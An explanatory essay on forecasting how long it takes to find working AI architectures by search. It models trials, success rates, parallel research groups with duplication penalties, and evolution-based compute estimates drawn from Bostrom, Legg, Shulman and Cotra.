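# Estimating how long it takes to find working AI architectures by search

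## Conceptual problems and engineering work: what has to be estimated

An AI system's architecture is its design, which includes its components, how they connect and how they learn, but not what the system has learned. Most current systems are neural networks, which hold millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training run is the long computation that adjusts those numbers until the network does its task well. To build a new kind of system, researchers must first think of the right sort of design, then try versions of it, fix what breaks and enlarge what succeeds until one works. Anyone who forecasts when a new kind of AI will arrive is estimating how long both jobs will take, even if the forecast doesn't separate them.

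### Trials and search spaces

Designers fix many settings before a training run starts, such as the number of layers in the network or the learning rate, which governs the size of each adjustment. These settings are hyperparameters. European law draws the same line. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the AI Act's list of definitions, training data serve to fit a system's "learnable parameters", and validation data serve to tune its "non-learnable" ones. The list also covers the floating-point operation, or FLOP, the unit in which developers count the computation that training uses. For practical purposes one FLOP is one addition or multiplication. (FLOPS, or FLOP/s, is a rate: operations per second.)

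Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in *Attention Is All You Need*. They trained their larger model for 3.5 days on eight chips and estimated each chip's speed at 9.5 trillion operations a second. The product of these figures is 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. Their smaller model took 12 hours on the same machine.

Suppose a network design leaves five choices open, with ten options for each, giving 100,000 possible variants. The set of variants is the search space, and each variant that someone builds, trains and scores is a trial. If 100 of the variants work, the success rate per trial, p, is one in a thousand. At 12 hours a trial, one eight-chip machine would take about 137 years to test every variant, and a thousand such machines would take 50 days. A sixth choice with ten options would multiply both times by ten. A group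 doesn't have to test every variant to find one that works, and a short formula turns p into the number of trials it should expect to need.

In real search spaces, evaluating one design can take many trials. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide for engineers, points out that the best learning rate usually depends on the architecture, so a fair comparison between a five-layer and a six-layer network requires tuning the learning rate separately for each. With a bad learning rate, a good design can look like a bad one. The guide also notes that most automated searches run inside a space that a person defined. The same is true of much of neural architecture search, in which an algorithm chooses a network's design from options that a person has set.

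### Where the border lies

A problem is conceptual if the search space contains no working design, or if nobody can say what the space is. If none of the 100,000 variants works, for example, a thousand machines will test them all in fifty days without bringing anyone closer to a working system. Engineering work begins once the space contains a working design and the job is to find it, tune it and scale it up.

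Taken literally, the definition makes every problem an engineering problem, because the set of all computer programs up to some enormous length is a search space that contains every working design that fits. The distinction between conceptual problems and engineering is only meaningful for spaces that a research group could search with the machines it has. That makes it a matter of degree, and a new idea can then count as anything that replaces a hopeless space with one where p is tolerable.

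Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, made nearly the same distinction, using the names "grind" and "insight". They argued that people predict grind fairly well. Managers estimate the length of projects reasonably well, at least when they are not working on them, and even video games, which involve a lot of creative work, tend to come out not absurdly far from the promised date. They considered insight much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, for which they saw no clear way to estimate the time to a proof. They thought AI was harder still, because the hypothesis at least has an exact statement, whereas nobody can state which insights AI lacks. If any one of several insights would suffice, they noted, the wait for the first is shorter, but a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming that several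 would.

The Riemann hypothesis has since been proved. AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof in November 2026, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), though human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. This does not make the date any more predictable. Armstrong and Sotala took the problem's age as a hint that a solution was not close, which held true for fourteen years until the proof arrived. But the proof does suggest that computation can now provide some insight, at least where the question is exact and a machine can check the answer. The search for a missing architecture meets only the second condition, because researchers can score a candidate but cannot specify what they are looking for.

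### How the transformer moved the border

Before 2017 the leading translation systems were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word after another. Designers already used attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh the relevance of each word to each other word, but they nearly always attached it to a recurrent network. The new idea in the transformer was to drop the recurrence and keep the attention. No choice of layer count or learning rate turns a recurrent network into a transformer, so a search over those settings, however long, would have missed it.

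A footnote to the paper lists individual contributions. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention, and Noam Shazeer proposed the particular form of attention. Niki Parmar "designed, implemented, tuned and evaluated countless model variants", and Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez spent "countless long days" on a new codebase that sped up everyone's research. By this account, the idea was a small part of the labour, but the rest of the work depended on it.

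The scaling factor in attention is hard to classify as either conceptual or engineering work. Attention scores the match between two words by the dot product of two lists of d numbers. If the numbers are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, so its typical size grows as √d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores left the network with almost no signal to learn from, so they divided every score by √d. In their base model, d = 64, so they divided by 8. Seeing the problem took some theory, but an engineer could have found the same fix by trying different scaling factors.

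Once the idea existed, variants of it succeeded easily. The paper lists eighteen changes to the base model, which scored 25.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Using one attention head instead of eight gave 24.9, using two layers instead of six gave 23.7, and the best of the eighteen reached 26.2. None of them failed outright. The table overstates the success rate of the original search, because it includes only small departures from a design that already worked and leaves out Parmar's countless other variants. Such omissions are common. In the introduction to its tuning guide, Google complains of the "toil and guesswork" behind working networks and says that papers gloss over the process to tell a cleaner story.

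Once the transformer was public, other groups could start from it and treat its numbers of layers and heads as ordinary hyperparameters. Companies that can learn from the leaders should in theory need fewer experiments of their own. The research organisation Epoch AI looked for evidence of this in the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, by comparing the computing used for their final training runs with their total research computing. MiniMax's ratio fits the theory but Z.ai's does not, so the question remains open. The distinction between conceptual problems and engineering work is still in use. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from Google DeepMind, lists the scaling of models and data separately from "technological paradigm shifts" among four routes to superintelligence.

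### A sum of four times

The quantity to estimate is the calendar time from today to a working system. As a first approximation it is a sum:

T = T(idea) + T(search) + T(build) + T(run)

Here T(idea) is the time until someone thinks of the right sort of design, T(search) is the time to find a variant that works, T(build) is the time to write the tools and scale the design up, and T(run) is the length of the final training run. The stages overlap because groups write tools while they search, and if a design fails at full size, they have to search again. A system that needs several ideas has several idea times, which should be summed only if each idea depends on the one before. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has estimated the later stages separately.

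Adding groups and computation helps most with search time, because trials can run in parallel. But Google recommends working in rounds, where the results of one set of experiments decide what the next set should test, so a group must read the first round's results before it starts the second, however many machines it has. Parallel groups also repeat some of one another's work, so doubling the number of groups less than doubles progress, a loss called the duplication penalty. Developers still spend heavily on trials. Based on media reports, Epoch AI concluded that most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 was experiment compute, which is used for trials rather than for final training runs or serving users. Whether small trials are worth the money depends on scale transfer, the degree to which designs that do best at small scale also do best at large scale.

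Adding research groups shortens the time needed to find ideas if the groups think differently from one another, but hardly at all if they share the same assumptions. More computation shortens it only indirectly, by making unusual ideas easier to test. Additional computers don't speed up writing and debugging software unless AI systems do the programming, and an extra research group reduces the others' build time only if it shares its tools.

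The final run is the easiest of the four to bound. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and estimated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. A run of L years that must finish by a fixed date has to start L years earlier, with worse chips and methods. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, the useful work done is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which peaks at L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, and that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a fixed level of performance 3-fold a year. Then g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 ≈ 1.40, and L ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* disputes the model. It finds that past runs stayed within all but the shortest of the model's limits, but that the data do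 not support its account of how developers behave. The dispute matters little for the total estimate, because developers can also use more chips instead of more months, and an error of half a year in the run is small next to the uncertainty about how long it takes to find the idea.

### Bostrom in 1998 and Legg in 2009

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) made an early attempt to quantify the missing ideas. He proposed copying the brain's principles but not its biology. Hardware aside, he thought this required a rich flow of sensory input, which cameras and microphones could already supply, the right learning rules, perhaps "as few as two or three", and an adequate initial architecture. He expected the initial architecture to be fairly simple. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive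 to visual features, so the cortex seems to start out as general-purpose tissue. He also argued that evolution had too little time between the apes and humans to encode much specialised content in the genes. For the neuroscience he offered "a wild guess: something like fifteen years", which meant 2012, on the grounds that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years before.

Armstrong and Sotala classify Bostrom's paper as a "Moore's law hence AI" forecast, one that treats the problem as pure grind. That is a little unfair, since Bostrom treats software separately and says what is missing. But their criticism does apply to his fifteen-year estimate, which extends the field's recent pace to a discovery it had not yet made. In postscripts from 2005 and 2008, Bostrom himself reported no major breakthrough in general AI.

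He also misplaced the border between conceptual problems and engineering work. He thought backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each number in a network, did not scale well beyond a few thousand neurons, so he looked to the brain for better rules. Today's largest networks learn by backpropagation. The limit that looked like a missing concept in 1998 was largely a shortage of computation, data and engineering.

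Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009) that computer power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is a system able to do nearly all the intellectual work people do, though sources differ on the exact threshold. Legg thought the main problem was finding the right algorithms. More computation would still help researchers search for them, and would let a less efficient algorithm suffice. He thought neuroscientists already had a decent outline of how the brain learns from reward. He called the cortex "the really tough nut", but expected machine learning to supply a substitute for it within ten years, without much help from neuroscience. His most likely date for AGI was 2025, his average 2028, and his 90% range 2018 to 2036.

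In the comments, Carl Shulman objected that such a narrow range needs an explanation of why other experts disagree, and named one who did, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum. Legg based his case on hints. For example, the brain uses a known form of reinforcement learning, so a designer knows that this method can be part of a working system. As such hints accumulate, he wrote, the space known to hold a working design "contracts exponentially". In the five-choice network, a hint that settles one choice leaves 10,000 variants, and a second leaves 1,000. But a wrong hint can rule out every working design and turn an engineering problem back into a conceptual one. A designer who insisted on likeness to the brain would have ruled out backpropagation, which Bostrom had already described as biologically unrealistic.

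Legg had described the engineering stage in a talk in London that Halloween, which Wood (2009) summarised in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. According to this summary, by the early 2020s desktop computers would reach a petaflop (10^15 operations a second), AI researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks (a kind of neural network popular at the time of the talk), and science would understand the brain's reward learning fairly well. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI designs, and the promising designs would get time on exaflop supercomputers, a thousand times faster than the desktops.

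The hardware arrived roughly on time. A supercomputer officially reached an exaflop in 2022, and desktop machines reached a petaflop, though only in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks tolerate. Many groups did compete, and promising designs did move to very large machines, but the designs were not especially brain-like. Vaswani and colleagues justified self-attention by how much computation each layer needs, how much of it can run in parallel and how short the path is between distant words, and none of those reasons comes from neuroscience.

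By 2023 Legg thought it was mostly clear how to close the remaining gaps. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he told Patel that language models lacked episodic memory, the rapid learning of specific events, and that fixing this would probably take a change of architecture and not just more scale. Yet he saw no "big blockers", and he gave AGI by 2028 a 50% chance.

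## How the number of trials and research groups sets the waiting time

Of the four times that add up to the wait for a new kind of system, search time is the one that elementary probability handles best. Suppose every trial has the same chance p of yielding a working design, and no trial affects any other. One trial fails with probability 1 − p, so n trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. A group that wants to succeed with confidence c must run enough trials to bring that figure down to 1 − c, which means

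n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, the denominator ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n is about 0.69/p for a 50% chance of at least one success, 2.3/p for 90% and 4.6/p for 99%. Going from 90% to 99% only doubles the number of trials needed, while a success rate ten times lower than expected multiplies it by ten.

In the five-choice network, 100 of the 100,000 variants work, so p is 1/1,000 and reaching 90% confidence takes 2,302 trials. One eight-chip machine would take a little over three years to run them, compared with 137 years to test every variant. In a harder search, with p = 1/5,000, reaching 90% confidence takes 11,512 trials. Half of such searches would end within 3,466 trials, and the average length is 5,000.

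### Random search and the 59-trial rule

Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, applied this reasoning to tuning. In random search, a program picks each hyperparameter at random from a range instead of working through a grid. If the good settings fill a fraction v/V of the search space, T random trials hit them at least once with probability 1 − (1 − v/V)^T. A 95% chance of a hit takes 299 trials if the target fills 1% of the space, as in their example, and 59 if it fills 5%. *Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization for Kernel Ridge Regression* (2018), a paper on traffic prediction, uses the same formula to show that 50 trials give a chance above 90% of hitting a 5% target.

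The rule sounds more powerful than it is because the number 59 does not depend on how many settings there are. "The best 5%" is a rank, so every search space has a best 5%, even one in which nothing works. Fifty-nine random trials of recurrent networks would very probably have found a good recurrent network, but they would not have found a transformer.

The fraction of designs that work tends to shrink as more settings have to be right at once, unlike the fraction that rank highly. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a case in which the fraction that work halves with each setting that matters. With three such settings, a 95% chance of finding at least one working design requires 23 trials. By the same formula, ten settings require 3,067 trials and twenty require about 3.1 million.

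Bergstra and Bengio's experiments give some grounds for optimism about the number of trials needed. They tuned seven hyperparameters of small image classifiers and found that only one to four mattered much on any one dataset. Eight random trials matched or beat grid searches that averaged 100 trials. But they were tuning a kind of network already known to work.

### Koza's computational effort

In genetic programming, a computer breeds a population of programs over many generations, scoring each program and recombining the better ones. Some runs never produce a solution. *Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2007) quotes John Koza, who pioneered the method, as saying that when a run has failed, the experimenter cannot tell whether more generations would have produced a solution, or how many more. The experimenter therefore cannot measure the average time to a solution.

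Koza treated the whole run as a trial. An experimenter performs many runs and records P, the share that succeed by generation i. The trial formula then gives R, the number of runs needed for a chosen confidence that at least one will succeed, which Koza set at 99%. The computational effort is the number of programs the computer must score, M × i × R, where M is the population size. The experimenter repeats the calculation for every i and keeps the lowest figure.

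For example, suppose a population of 500 succeeds in 10% of runs by generation 20 and in 20% of runs by generation 50. Stopping at generation 20 requires 44 runs and 440,000 evaluations. Stopping at generation 50 requires 21 runs but 525,000 evaluations, so the shorter run is the better choice even though it fails more often. Groups that search for architectures face the same tradeoff when they decide how long to train each candidate, because a shorter trial uses less computation but is less likely to reveal a design that works.

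*Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy* (Poli and Yilmaz, 2026) revived the measure for ordinary machine learning, counting training steps instead of scored programs. It tested eleven models on five standard datasets. A single training run was enough for modest accuracy targets, but for targets near a model's limit, many short runs from different random starting points took the fewest total steps. The best strategies also used unusually large learning rates.

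To measure P, the two researchers performed 39,000 runs for each pairing of a model with a dataset, 200 for each combination of learning rate and data split. With 200 runs, the smallest nonzero success rate they could record was 1/200. Measuring a rate of 1/5,000 this way would take many thousands of runs, so a group would probably find a working design before it had a good estimate of how long the search should take.

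### Thirty groups

Suppose p = 1/5,000 and thirty research groups each run 100 trials a year. Together they run 3,000 trials a year and reach 90% confidence after 3.8 years. If each trial uses $100,000 of computing, the search costs $1.15 billion.

This assumes that thirty groups make discoveries thirty times as fast as one. Economists have a standard way to relax that assumption. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that data from industrialised economies contradict growth models in which more research effort brings faster growth. In the version of his model that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply to AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the rate of new discoveries is proportional to L^λ, where L is current research effort. There is no penalty for duplicated work if λ is 1, but if λ is 0.5, quadrupling the effort only doubles the rate.

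Applied to N groups that each run r trials a year, the waiting time becomes

T = n / (r × N^λ)

With λ = 0.5, thirty groups do the work of about 5.5 groups and need 21 years. They still pay for 3,000 trials a year, so the total cost rises to $6.3 billion, more than four-fifths of which goes to trials that add nothing new. Reducing the wait to 3.8 years again would take 900 groups.

| λ | Independent groups that thirty are worth | Years to 90% confidence | Computing bill |
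|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3.8 | $1.2 billion |
| 0.85 | 18 | 6.4 | $1.9 billion |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 21 | $6.3 billion |
| 0.4 | 3.9 | 30 | $8.9 billion |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 82 | $25 billion |

Published estimates of λ span nearly all the values in the table. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates for research input from 0.10 to 0.85, including Samuel Kortum's estimates of 0.12 to 0.3 from US patents. According to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Sequeira and Neves's meta-analysis, *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (2020), found fairly strong diminishing returns, which can mean that researchers cannot easily divide the work. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 0.4 for software research when setting one parameter and 0.14 when setting the next.

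None of these figures measures the exponent for the thirty-group example. Most of the studies relate patents or productivity to research spending or staff in whole countries. A low exponent in these studies could reflect duplicated work, but it could also mean that the extra researchers were less able or that the extra money went on higher salaries. An exponent of 0.5 is a reasonable middle guess, but a forecast that depends on it should also be run at 0.3 and 0.8.

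Chance alone cannot produce a penalty this large. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) simulated throwing 100 darts at random at a board with 100 cells, and about 36 landed on a cell already hit. On a board with 100,000 cells, 11,512 random throws would include only about 640 repeats, which the trial formula already allows for. For thirty groups to count as only 5.5, they must pick the same trials for the same reasons. Scherer notes that an organisation running several projects at once may favour certain broad approaches in all of them.

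The number of groups also matters less if computing limits them. If funders provide a total of $300 million a year, sixty groups can run 3,000 trials, the same number as thirty groups, so the extra groups help only if they try different things. Cunningham and colleagues list experiment compute and human labour as separate possible bottlenecks in AI research, and economists disagree about how far one can replace the other.

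### When parallel attempts pay

Economists have long defended some duplication in research, even though it looks wasteful. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) sets out a model for the US Air Force in which running several projects at once is most worthwhile when the advance sought is large, nobody can tell which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Scherer works through an example that Nelson published in 1961.

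The Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 0.4 probability of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. Building two in parallel raises the chance of at least one good design to 0.64 and lowers the expected totals to $88 million and 50.8 months. A third saves another four months but raises the expected cost to about $91 million. The third is worth building if the Air Force values each month at $1 million.

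Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. With up to three prototypes built this way, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, but the programme takes 65.7 months. Parallel work is faster than this sequential plan but costs more.

Running some projects in parallel and others later is often better than running them all at once or one at a time. In a 1966 calculation, Scherer assumed that each project had a 5% chance of success and aimed for a 95% chance overall. The cheapest plan over six periods ran 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 projects in turn, stopping at the first success. These add up to 60, one more than the formula's 59. The plan starts small because an early success makes the later projects unnecessary.

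Funders may also stop before they reach 90% confidence. In another of Scherer's calculations, each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and success brings $25,000 a year. If all the trials must run in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives only a 66% chance of success. Spreading them over two years raises the planned number to 174 and the chance to 83%. A forecast of when thirty groups will reach 90% confidence assumes that somebody will pay for the unlucky searches to the end, which is more likely when the expected payoff is higher. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* describes the opposite problem, in which competing firms may duplicate more work than is good for society, even after allowing for the better odds that duplication brings.

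Scherer's most famous example of parallel work is the atomic bomb project, in which US authorities backed five approaches to producing fissionable material, using methods that relied on different physics. Thirty similar AI groups might lack that variety. In December 1941 planners ranked the centrifuge as one of the two best methods, but it proved intractable and they cancelled its production plant eleven months later. If they had backed only their favourites, they could have lost a great deal of time.

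### Research as draws from a distribution

With a fixed p, each candidate either works or doesn't. A richer model gives each candidate a quality, drawn at random from some distribution, and tracks the best one so far. As the best one improves, a new draw is less likely to beat it. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, used this model to explain why US patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold.

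Jones (2022) proved in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that after K draws, the next one has about a 1/K chance of setting a new record, whatever the shape of the distribution. So after a group has run 5,000 trials, its next trial has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of improving on its best design.

The size of the improvements depends on the upper tail of the distribution, which describes how quickly very good designs become rare. In a thin, exponential tail, each equal step up in quality divides the chance by the same factor. Suppose the chance of beating a given score falls tenfold with every ten points. Then 100 trials typically reach a score of 20, 1,000 trials reach 30 and 10,000 reach 40. Going from 20 to 30 takes 900 extra trials, and going from 30 to 40 takes 9,000.

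In a Pareto tail, a type of fat tail, the chance of beating a score x falls only as a power of x. If that chance is 1/x², it typically takes 400 trials to reach 20, 900 to reach 30 and 1,600 to reach 40. The steps from 20 to 30 and from 30 to 40 take 500 and 700 extra trials, and each later ten-point step takes 200 more than the one before. Doubling the score always takes four times as many trials in total, so the number of trials grows by a fixed multiple if a forecaster measures gains in percentages, but not in points.

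Underestimating how good a system must be to work lengthens the wait much more when the distribution is thin-tailed than when it is fat-tailed. Suppose p, the chance that a draw clears the bar for a working system, is estimated at 1/5,000. This corresponds to a bar of 37 points in the thin-tailed example and 71 in the fat-tailed one. If the true bar is 50% higher, p drops to 1/11,250 in the fat-tailed case, and thirty independent groups need 8.6 years for 90% confidence instead of 3.8. In the thin-tailed case, p drops to about 1/354,000 and they need 271 years.

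It is unclear whether AI research draws its ideas from a distribution with a Pareto tail or a thin one. Jones points out that with a Pareto tail, the yearly flow of valuable new ideas should stay constant even as the number of researchers grows, whereas steady growth from a thin tail requires the flow to rise. He finds that patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, and takes this as evidence for the thin tail. Kortum started from the observation that patenting had been flat, so the answer depends partly on the period studied. In any case, patent counts are weak evidence about neural network designs.

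Jones also describes a way for progress to continue when the tail is thin. New ideas are often combinations of old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Ten components that a designer can include or leave out make 1,024 designs, and twenty make about a million. With a thin exponential tail, the best design then improves by a similar amount with each component added. But somebody has to evaluate the combinations, and the economist George Akerlof is said to have remarked that most of them are bad ideas, like chicken ice cream. In AI, evaluating a million designs takes a million training runs, unless judgement or a test that uses little compute can rule out the bad ones first.

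Researchers learn which designs to dismiss, and this can keep improvements from slowing down. *Innovation as a search process*, a short worked version of Kortum's model, first assumes a fixed number of researchers and a fixed distribution of design quality, in which case the rate of improvement falls towards zero. If each improvement also raises the minimum quality of later draws, because researchers stop trying designs far below the current best, improvements keep arriving at a constant rate. A new idea such as the transformer changes the distribution more abruptly, by moving the search to a region where working designs are common.

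### Guided trials, shared blind spots and linked steps

Researchers use the results of earlier trials to choose later ones, so real trials are neither random nor independent. Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with earlier work in which experts chose each batch of trials after seeing the last, on a harder tuning problem with up to 32 hyperparameters. The experts averaged 41 trials per dataset. Random search, with 128 trials, did worse on three of the eight datasets, about as well on four and better on one. Expert guidance therefore reduced the number of trials needed by at least a factor of three on some problems, though the experts also carried over what they learnt from one dataset to the next.

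How guidance affects the waiting time depends on whether p, the chance that a trial succeeds, rises or falls during the search. If p stays at 1/5,000, thirty independent groups can expect 0.6 working designs a year. They reach 90% confidence of finding at least one when the expected total reaches 2.3, which takes 3.8 years. If they learn from failures and p rises by half each year, the yearly figures are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.35, and the wait shortens to 2.6 years. But researchers usually try their most promising ideas first, which can make p fall. If it falls by a third each year, the yearly figures are 0.6, 0.4, 0.27 and so on. The total never exceeds 1.8, so the chance of success levels off at 83%.

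Shared blind spots put a similar limit on the chance of success. If there is a one-in-five chance that every group has adopted an assumption that excludes all the working designs, the chance that at least one group succeeds cannot exceed 80%, however many groups are searching. Guidance contributes to this problem, because groups that read the same papers learn to avoid the same regions of the search space. Adding one group with unusual assumptions may therefore raise the chance of success more than adding ten ordinary groups.

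When a system needs two new parts, each with a success rate of 1/5,000, the waiting time depends on whether a group can tell that it has found one of them. If it can, the two searches take 10,000 trials in total on average. If neither part improves the score until both are in place, the success rate is 1/5,000 squared, or one in 25 million, and thirty independent groups would need about 19,000 years to have a 90% chance of finding both. A search through many parts is practical only when researchers can detect partial success, so a good test for it can save more time than a large increase in computing.

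Running experiments in successive rounds, as Google recommends, also sets a minimum waiting time. Eight three-month rounds take two years, however many groups take part.

### When nobody knows the success rate

The calculation's largest weakness is that nobody knows the success rate p for a kind of system that does not yet exist. Experiments with AI agents have begun to measure success rates, but only for particular kinds of trial. Early failures are weak evidence about p, because ruling out a rate of 1/5,000 at 95% confidence requires almost 15,000 trials without a success. Running that many would take all thirty groups five years. Poli and Yilmaz also warn that estimates of computational effort become highly unreliable when the success rate is close to zero.

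Suppose a forecaster considers three values equally likely: 1/500, 1/5,000 and 1/50,000. With thirty independent groups, the chance that the search is still going after t years is the average of three exponential curves:

P(T > t) = (e^(−6t) + e^(−0.6t) + e^(−0.06t)) / 3

The median wait is about one year, slightly less than the 1.2 years for a rate of exactly 1/5,000, because the optimistic possibility can shorten it only a little. The time to 90% confidence, however, rises from 3.8 years to 20, because the pessimistic possibility accounts for almost all waits longer than the first few years. Adding the duplication penalty with λ = 0.5 increases the 20 years to 110.

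A continuous spread of possibilities can give an even heavier tail. Let s be the expected number of working designs a year, and suppose the forecaster's uncertainty about s follows an exponential distribution with mean 0.6. Averaging e^(−st) over that distribution gives

P(T > t) = 1 / (1 + 0.6t)

The probability that the search has not yet succeeded after t years falls roughly as 1/t, which is slower than any exponential. The median wait is 1.7 years and the time to 90% confidence is 15 years, but the average wait is infinite because the wait grows without limit as s approaches zero. A single expected date is therefore meaningless for a search like this, and a forecast has to state several percentiles.

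Failure alone can also lengthen the expected remaining wait. With the three equally likely rates, the average wait at the start is 6.2 years. After three years without success, the rate of 1/500 is practically ruled out and the rate of 1/50,000 has a probability of 83%, so the average remaining wait rises to 14 years.

If the search space contains no working design, p = 0. Then ln(1 − p) is zero, and the number of trials needed is infinite at any level of confidence. The problem is conceptual, because more trials cannot solve it. Poli and Yilmaz give the example of a learning algorithm that reaches the same inadequate accuracy on every run, so its computational effort is infinite. An algorithm with the same average accuracy that succeeds on half its runs and fails badly on the rest has a finite computational effort, so it is the better choice.

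A forecaster who assigns a probability of 10% to p = 0 and 30% to each of the three earlier rates can never be more than 90% confident of eventual success. Three years of failure raise the probability that p = 0 to 25%, and twenty years raise it to just over half. Even then, the forecaster cannot tell from the failures alone whether the search space contains no working designs or extremely few.

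## Evolution as an estimate of how much search is needed

Natural selection produced the human brain from random variation, without a designer, so at least one search is known to have found general intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers inferred from this that engineers can probably produce human-level AI before long. If they are right, the size of evolution's search is an upper limit on how much search engineers need. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separated two forms of this argument and tried to estimate that limit.

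### Two forms of the argument

Both forms start from the premises that evolution produced human intelligence and that this shows the task is "non-hard" for evolution, meaning that evolution on a planet like Earth doesn't need extraordinary luck to produce such intelligence.

The argument from problem difficulty uses evolution as evidence about the search space. If a process without foresight reached a working design, then working designs cannot be very rare or very isolated, and engineers should reach one too. This version requires no estimate of computation, but it assumes that whatever is not hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this assumption needs support from something other than evolution, and that anyone sufficiently optimistic about engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

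An evolutionary algorithm is a program that varies and selects candidate designs, as Koza's genetic programming did. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that, with fast enough computers, engineers could use such programs to rerun the relevant part of evolution and get a similar result, without having to think of the right sort of design themselves. The argument also assumes that fast enough computers will exist before long, which a forecaster can try to calculate.

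### The calculation

One way to measure evolution's search is to count each creature as a trial. The computer scientist Eric Baum roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead, because most creatures had no brain and the part of a trial that takes the most computation is scoring it, which for intelligence means letting a brain develop, learn and act.

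The estimate starts with 10^19 living insects, each with the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24 neurons. This is a generous figure, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Multiplying by ten to cover all other animals gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the sum, because before agriculture they had fewer than 10^18 neurons in total. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so a simulation of their evolution has to cover a billion years, and to finish in one year it must run a billion times faster than evolution did.

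The cost of simulating a neuron depends on the detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOPS. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million, and still more detailed models add three or four orders of magnitude. Models that treat whole systems of neurons at once could take two or three orders of magnitude less than the simple one, or as little as 1 FLOPS per neuron. The required speed of the computer is then

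neurons × speed-up × FLOPS per neuron

which gives 10^25 × 10^9 × 1 = 10^34 FLOPS with the cheapest model, 10^37 with the simple one, about 10^40 with Hodgkin–Huxley and about 10^44 with the most detailed.

The paper gives the range as 10^31 to 10^44. The upper figure follows from the inputs, but the lower one should be 10^34, a thousand times larger. To get 10^31, simulating each neuron would have to take only a thousandth of an operation per second, and the paper mentions no neuron model that needs so little computation.

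The correction doesn't affect the argument, because both figures were far beyond what computers could do. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years. At that pace, the largest machines would take a century to reach 10^31 FLOPS and about 121 years to reach 10^34.

### Savings of 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude

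Shulman and Bostrom thought engineers who reran evolution could avoid many of its inefficiencies. Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defenses against parasites. Mutations that had always been lethal kept occurring, and selection often worked against intelligence, because bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature. Shulman and Bostrom could find no basis for estimating the gain in efficiency, which for all they knew could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

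The table applies those savings to the corrected range and extends the 6.7-year trend from 2012.

| Saving | Cheapest neuron model | Year reached | Most detailed model | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^34 FLOPS | 2133 | 10^44 FLOPS | 2200 |
| 5 orders | 10^29 | 2099 | 10^39 | 2166 |
| 10 orders | 10^24 | 2066 | 10^34 | 2133 |
| 25 orders | 10^9 | before 2012 | 10^19 | 2032 |

The estimate runs from "already possible" to the year 2200, which is too wide a range to give a useful date. The uncertainty about how much less computation a search would need than evolution did spans 20 orders of magnitude, compared with 10 for the uncertainty about how to simulate a neuron, so better neuroscience would not narrow the range much. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the reduction would be large enough and relied instead on the argument from problem difficulty, which also gives no date.

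### Cotra's evolution anchor

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses evolution as one of six biological anchors for estimating the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. The evolution anchor is a total in FLOP, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's figures are rates, in FLOP per second.

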